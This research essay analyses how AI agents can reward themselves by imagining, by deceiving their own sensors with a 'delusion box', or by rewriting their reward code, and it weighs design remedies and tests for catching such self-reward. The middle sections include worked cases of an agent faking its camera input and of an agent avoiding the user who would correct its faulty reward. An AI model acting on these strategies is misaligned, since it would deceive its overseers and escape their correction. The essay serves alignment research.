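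Similar failures have occurred with other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. One general model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across methods that take the reward from the model itself. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model. Training on a small set of problems could prevent the collapse.

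He et al. argue that these methods mostly strengthen what a model already tends to say. Suppose a model tries a problem 32 times and answers "7" fourteen times, "9" ten times and various other things the rest of the time. Majority voting rewards every "7", so "7" becomes more common. If "9" was correct, the model can stop giving that answer entirely.

However, this can't explain all of the early improvement, because models also get better at problems where their majority answer was wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found a likely reason. Each training update combines many questions, and at ordinary batch sizes a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Mistakes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct labels push in a shared direction. For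 example, a hundred equal pushes in random directions typically move something about ten times as far as one push, compared with a hundred times as far if they all point the same way.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing correct labels. Flipping 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping 30% by a consistent rule based on answer length destroyed it. Training on the correct answers still produced the better final model.

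### Evidence from outside

All these systems are trained to maximize a score that only roughly measures success. The outcome depends mostly on whether outside evidence keeps correcting how that score is assigned. DreamerV3's reward predictor trains on each new real game, so it can unlearn a false reward once the agent tries to collect it. With self-grading and majority voting, training changes both the model's answers and how they are scored, and no outside evidence corrects the scoring.

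Outside evidence can be useful even when much of it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues also trained models on answer keys that contained deliberate mistakes. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a perfect key. The Qwen models kept improving on maths and science even with 70% wrong, though others did worse once half the answers were wrong. Over a long training run, an outside key with many mistakes can therefore be safer than a judge that changes with the model.

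Outside checks can also prevent failures in methods that start from the model's own answers. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a popular wrong answer gains votes each round until an external tool checks the work. Rewards based on checking answers, which can be much easier than finding them, produced steady improvement without the usual collapse in tests by He and colleagues, who call this evidence preliminary.

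Dreamer 4 is a partial exception, because it gets no new evidence while it practises in imagination. But its reward model was trained on real records, and freezing the predictor and limiting unfamiliar behaviour seem to have kept that reward model useful. A brain-like AGI that kept learning for years would have more chances to enter situations where its reward model was inaccurate.

The harm from the judge's errors would also depend on whether they tended in the same direction. An AGI that overrated some charity projects and underrated others might lose little overall, because its mistakes would often cancel. The errors would add up if it overrated every project that made it think of grateful patients. Evidence about patients' health might correct this, but it could take months to arrive, whereas a player can see within minutes whether a move in a game has worked.

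None of these experiments let an agent choose between imagining and acting. Researchers could test this choice more directly by giving a Dreamer-style agent an extra action that lets it pause, imagine a scene and collect whatever reward its predictor gave for that scene. If the agent still returned to the game, they could remove the real records, the frozen predictor or the limit on unfamiliar behaviour, one at a time, and see when it stopped playing.

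## Designs that keep an AI from rewarding itself by imagining

If a Dreamer-style agent stopped playing once it could collect reward for imagined scenes, its designers could try several repairs. Most of these resemble a check that people have, according to one of the five views. Nearly every repair also affects how much reward an AI gets from things it believes but can't see, so the designers would have to decide how much it should get.

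### Protecting the judge

One way to prevent this is to train the judge only on real outcomes and give the chooser no way to alter it. This stops the system from simply raising its own scores.

But learning from "only real outcomes" can mean two things. Suppose the judge gives an imagined meal a value of 0.9. If the judge stops learning whenever the system imagines something, the value stays at 0.9. If it instead treats each imagined meal as a real event that no meal followed, and corrects a fifth of the error each time, the value drops below 0.07 after twelve imagined meals, and the toy agent goes back to cooking.

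The second arrangement works better for the toy agent, but it would also teach a system to stop worrying about people it can't see. A system that worries about a sick person in another town usually gets no confirmation through its senses either, so the worry would gradually fade. According to *Reward Function Design*, people's compassion lasts because the relevant predictor follows the first arrangement.

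*Features as Rewards* (2026) used a shielded judge for a narrow purpose, training a language model to make fewer false statements. The judge was a probe, a small detector that estimates a model's beliefs from its internal activity. During training, the probe read the activity of the original model, not the copy being trained, so the copy could affect its score only through the text it wrote. The training reduced made-up claims by 58%, and the probe cost roughly a hundredth as much as using a strong language model as the judge.

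The researchers then connected the probe to the trained copy, and it picked the best of several answers about as well as before, so training apparently hadn't taught the model to fool the probe. This is encouraging, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning for years, and an old copy might lack the concepts needed to evaluate the AGI's new thoughts.

### A sensor that can overrule the judge

An independent sensor can catch errors that the judge would never correct. Suppose a robot has to keep a village's water tank full, and a float in the tank measures the level. If the robot imagines a full tank when the tank is empty, the float still reads empty, and that reading replaces the judge's estimate. Nutrients in the gut provide the same kind of check on imagined food.

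Timing is a problem, as it was for the cake, because the robot may have to carry water for an hour before the float moves and needs some reward from its own forecast in the meantime. Designers could make that reward provisional. If the robot gets 0.9 for expecting a full tank and the float hasn't risen within the hour, it loses the 0.9. A simple time limit fails when a system drifts from one daydream to the next, but this rule takes back the reward for each daydream that doesn't come true in time.

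The robot would have to repay the imagined reward with interest. If it values a reward 1% less for each minute of delay, a loss of 0.9 an hour away counts as only 0.49 now, so a daydream that gives it 0.9 now still gains it 0.41. It would have to repay about 1.65 to break even.

Engineers already use simpler outside checks, such as tools that verify a language model's answers. But no instrument measures whether a distant stranger is happy, and a robot that can reach the sensor behind its reward can falsify the reading.

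### Labels for thoughts

Designers could also label each thought as perceived, believed, planned or imagined, and multiply its reward by a factor that depends on the label. Plans and fantasies could then have different discounts, which the toy case requires because planned meals must keep more than a third of their value and fantasies less than about 8%. If plans keep 60%, planning to cook is worth 0.54, more than the 0.3 of effort. If fantasies keep 5%, ten daydreams bring 0.45, less than the 0.7 from a real meal.

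The agent could then keep planning meals without cooking any, and ten abandoned plans would earn it a total reward of 5.4. So plans also need something like the loan, which subtracts the reward the agent collected for any plan it drops.

Unlike a brain, DreamerV3's software doesn't have to work out afterwards which scenes were imaginary, because it keeps records of the real game. Separating belief from imagination is much harder, because the same world model produces the thought that patients in another town are recovering whether the system believes it or is only supposing it.

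The computer scientist Bill Hibbard noticed a similar separation in himself. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he writes that films update his models of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real world, and that the two kinds of model have very different roles in his motivation. His account is introspective and doesn't explain how an AI would learn to keep them separate. None of the systems described so far has all four labels.

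### Diminishing returns

A system could also get less reward each time it repeats a thought. If the first daydream about a meal is worth 0.9 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 1.8. But an agent with 100 different daydreams could collect up to 180, and a machine could produce small variations endlessly. The rule also does harm where repetition is good, because saving a tenth patient would earn much less reward than saving the first, even though it matters as much.

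Limiting the total reward for each need seems better than limiting it for each thought. All unconfirmed thoughts about food could share one allowance of, say, 0.5, which only a real meal refills. A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested that the brain does something related, issuing a reward when a quantity it controls reaches its target and a penalty when it strays too far. Byrnes agreed. It is fairly clear what should refill the allowance for hunger, but designers would have to choose what refills the one for approval.

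The nearest existing relative is a curiosity reward, which some AI systems get for novelty and which shrinks as things become familiar.

Another reader recommends a different kind of diminishing return, setting the AI's reward to 1 − *e*^(−α*w*), where *w* is what it earns and α sets how much it dislikes risk. This is mainly meant to make an AI prefer a safe payment to a risky takeover, though the reader also expects it to make reward hacking easy to prevent. It wouldn't help the toy agent, because the daydream would still give more reward than the meal. With α at 1, the daydream's 0.9 becomes 0.59 and the meal's 0.7 becomes 0.50.

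### Penalties for uncertainty

Designers could train several judges on different experiences and reduce the reward when they disagree. Suppose three judges all score a real meal at about 0.7, but score a bizarre daydream at 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The daydream's average is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.49. If the system subtracts twice the standard deviation, the daydream's reward falls to about −0.08.

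This works best against strange thoughts. All three judges have plenty of experience with food, so they may all rate an ordinary daydream about dinner at 0.9, and then no penalty applies. Dreamer 4's penalty for straying from familiar behaviour is similar and probably has the same limit.

A large penalty would also make a system reluctant to try anything new, or to help people it knows little about. A comment under *Reward Function Design* suggests a gentler approach, in which an agent treats reward as fallible evidence of what is valuable. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid irreversible acts, because it might later find that it had misjudged them.

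### An agent that can deceive its own senses

All these repairs assume that the system's information about the world is accurate, but a capable system might be able to change that information. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this with a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses, and that the agent can program to show anything. A label for imagined thoughts wouldn't apply to the false scene, because the agent perceives it through its senses.

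For the water robot, the box could be a photograph of a full tank that it hangs in front of its camera. Suppose the robot gets its reward when the camera shows a full tank, and carrying water fills the tank 80% of the time. The photograph shows a full tank every time, so it brings more reward.

The robot might not be sure that the trick will work. Let *p* be the probability it gives to this, and *r* the average reward it expects without the trick. Using the trick brings at least *p*. Not using it brings at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the robot expects full reward in any world where the trick fails. Using it is therefore better once

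*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.8, the robot uses the photograph once it is about 83% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be.

They found that an agent with a single goal is more easily tempted to use the box, because in their model the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, the agent will try the box when it thinks the chance that the box works is greater than 1 in 128. An agent that gets reward for correct predictions also uses the box, to show itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, since it learns nothing more about the world from scenes it has programmed. But such an agent wouldn't care whether the village had water.

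Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and see clearly because it needs to falsify only the reward. They argue that if its surroundings could alter its code, it would behave much like an agent whose only aim was to survive. The agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power, and some of the arguments are not full proofs.

### Rewarding the state of the world model

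In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes computing an agent's reward from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, so he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

In one of his two worked examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then resets at random. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the value one step ahead. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so it earns 0.875 per step on average. The agent keeps watching because feeding itself a false view would leave it guessing, which earns only 0.5 on average.

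The proposal requires writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned the model that the description must match. If the description matches the wrong part of the model, the agent will be rewarded for the wrong thing. For example, the water robot's model would include both the water level and the picture on its camera, which would have agreed throughout its training. If the description matched the picture instead of the water level, the robot would still use the photograph.

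*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replies to Hibbard that basing reward on the state of a model doesn't guarantee safety, because some such reward functions directly favour self-delusion. Hibbard responded that his version was different in spirit. He hadn't claimed a general proof, and he accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) that the model has to be accurate. He adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

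### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent might also change its reward function. The robot, for example, could rewrite its reward code so that it always received 1. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse a remedy they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent scores every possible future with its current reward function. That function gives 0 for an empty tank even in a future where the code has been rewritten, so the robot gains nothing by planning a rewrite.

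This doesn't stop the robot from using the photograph, because its present reward function may rely on the camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining this design with Hibbard's idea and basing the reward on the agent's beliefs. The table shows how four versions of the robot would score their options.

| How the robot scores a plan | Carry water | Hang up the photograph | Rewrite the reward code |
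|---|---|---|---|
| By the camera picture, with whatever reward code it has later | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| By the camera picture, with its present code | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| By its belief about the tank, with whatever code it has later | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| By its belief about the tank, with its present code | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last robot carries water. It also would not choose to sit and imagine a full tank, because it predicts that the tank would stay empty. However, this analysis covers only what an agent plans to do. If reward also strengthens habits afterwards, the robot could still start daydreaming without planning to.

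An agent that judges plans by its present reward function can also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid that is meant to collect diamonds, but whose code mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks. If the agent takes into account that different code would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user who would correct the code and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its code will never change, it neither avoids the user nor edits the code, so the user corrects the code and the agent collects diamonds. The second design seems better for preventing daydreams, because engineers who discovered that the code rewarded daydreaming would want to correct it.

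The analysis assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which would be false if, for example, people read the agent's code and decided whether to trust it. The examples are tiny, and Everitt and colleagues say that turning these principles into practical algorithms is an important next step.

Another of their designs suits approval particularly well. The agent treats a person's feedback as evidence about what that person wants, and tries to achieve that. Imagined praise would not help it, because it contains no new information. But designers would have to specify how people's feedback relates to their wishes, and a mistake could lead the agent to ignore real corrections. The agent might also seek information so aggressively that it interrogated people by force.

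### Caring about people out of sight

The best protection against daydreams would be to reward a system only for what its sensors confirm, but such a system would ignore everyone it couldn't sense. Suppose an AGI is responsible for ten sick people in a room and ninety in a distant town it can't observe. It has enough medicine to cure 72 of the ninety. Its reward is the number of recoveries that its reward function counts, minus its effort.

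| Plan | People really helped | Reward if it requires sensory proof | Reward if belief is enough | Reward if imagining is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the ten in the room (effort 2) | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Send medicine to the town (effort 12) | 72 | −12 | 60 | 60 |
| Read only cheerful news until it believes 85 in the town are recovering (effort 1) | 0 | −1 | 84 | 84 |
| Picture 1,000 healthy people (no effort) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

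If the reward requires sensory proof, the AGI treats the people in the room but doesn't send medicine to the town. If belief is enough, sending medicine becomes worthwhile, but the AGI gets a larger reward from reading cheerful news. If imagining is enough, the AGI daydreams instead of helping anyone.

A careful planner might reject the cheerful news because it foresees that reading it won't cure anyone. But the AGI could come across the news by chance, feel the reward, and gradually learn to look for more.

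Human sympathy has the same weakness. *Social drives 1* points out that if thinking about a friend's suffering is unpleasant, people can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by looking away or by coming to see the friend as an enemy or as unimportant. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever do pay attention, and he thinks several other drives are responsible. People enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate, anxiety pulls their attention back to the problem, and love may do so too. An AGI designed with sympathy but without these other drives might look away much more often than people do.

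Rewarding belief less than proof doesn't solve the problem, because the cheerful news always brings more belief for less effort. Surprise inspections of the town could solve it, if the AGI's reward then changes to match what the inspectors find. If the AGI sent the medicine, its belief was accurate, so an inspection doesn't change its reward on average. If it only read the news, it loses the reward for all 85 imaginary recoveries. Sending medicine becomes the better choice once inspections happen more than 28% of the time. If each correction, up or down, is tripled, inspections 10% of the time are enough.

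Nobody can inspect a planet of distant aliens or the feelings of someone who has died, so designers would have to hope that the honest habits an AGI learns from things it can check carry over to such cases.

Setting the reward for imagining is harder, because the AGI can always imagine more people. If each imaginary person gave 5% as much reward as a real one, imagining 1,000 would give 50, which is less than the 60 from sending medicine, but imagining 2,000 would give 100. It seems safer to give no reward for imagined people and let the critic predict what a plan would achieve, then use later results to correct the prediction.

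### When the AI's concepts change

A judge that reads beliefs can fail even if nobody tampers with it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a world model stores 90% confidence in one possibility over another as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the first number used to represent confidence that patients were well, a judge that still read it that way would now give more reward when the AGI believed they were ill.

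Freezing the world model would prevent this, but the AGI would then stop learning. Designers could instead retrain the judge whenever the model changed, using recorded scenes in which they knew who was well and who was ill. They could also compare how the old and new judges rank the same scenes, much as *Features as Rewards* did with its probe. Neither method covers situations unlike any in the recordings, which an AGI that made discoveries would often encounter.

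Labels could also become less reliable over time. A label based on a thought's vividness would fail once the AGI learned to imagine things as clearly as it saw them. Software that recorded where each thought came from would be more reliable, but some thoughts would still be hard to classify. For example, the AGI might run a detailed simulation of the town to estimate how many patients had recovered. The simulation is imaginary, but its result could be the AGI's best evidence about real people. The AGI would ignore the result if it were labelled as imagined, but would have a reason to prefer optimistic simulations if it were labelled as believed.

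More learning doesn't necessarily help, either. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict future observations does not reward it for tracking facts that those observations never reveal. If nothing the AGI will ever see depends on how the patients in the town are doing, its model may stop representing their condition, and the judge will be unable to read it from the model.

### Catching self-reward early

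A system that stopped working would be easy to notice, so tests should look for smaller signs of self-reward. One test is to run the system in a simulated world, then stop its actions from having any effect while still giving it accurate reports. Its reward should fall soon after the reports get worse. If it usually gets 0.8 a day and still gets 0.7 after weeks of failure, most of its reward doesn't depend on results.

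Engineers could also measure how much reward a system will give up for accurate information. In Hibbard's example, watching the variable raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.875, so the agent should be willing to sacrifice up to 0.375 per step to watch it. If it won't sacrifice nearly that much, either it has misjudged how useful watching is or some of its reward comes from elsewhere. For an AGI that manages hospital supplies, engineers could deduct a little reward for each ward report it requests. If it requested reports from wards that usually sent good news and declined equally useful ones from wards that sent bad news, it would be protecting a pleasant belief.

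Small biases, such as favouring the clinic because of its grateful patients, are harder to find when nobody knows which project is better. Engineers can avoid that problem by describing the same project twice, once plainly and once with a vivid picture of grateful patients, and asking the system to choose. Over 1,000 pairs, an unbiased system should pick the vivid version about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. Picking it 560 times would be strong evidence of bias. A capable system might notice that the projects were identical, so the engineers would need to place the two versions in separate, realistic decisions.

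Engineers should not train the system on the results of these tests, because a system trained against a detector can learn to evade it, as *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* warns. If they retrained a system until it passed one of these tests, they would need a different test to tell whether it had stopped rewarding itself or had only learned to pass.
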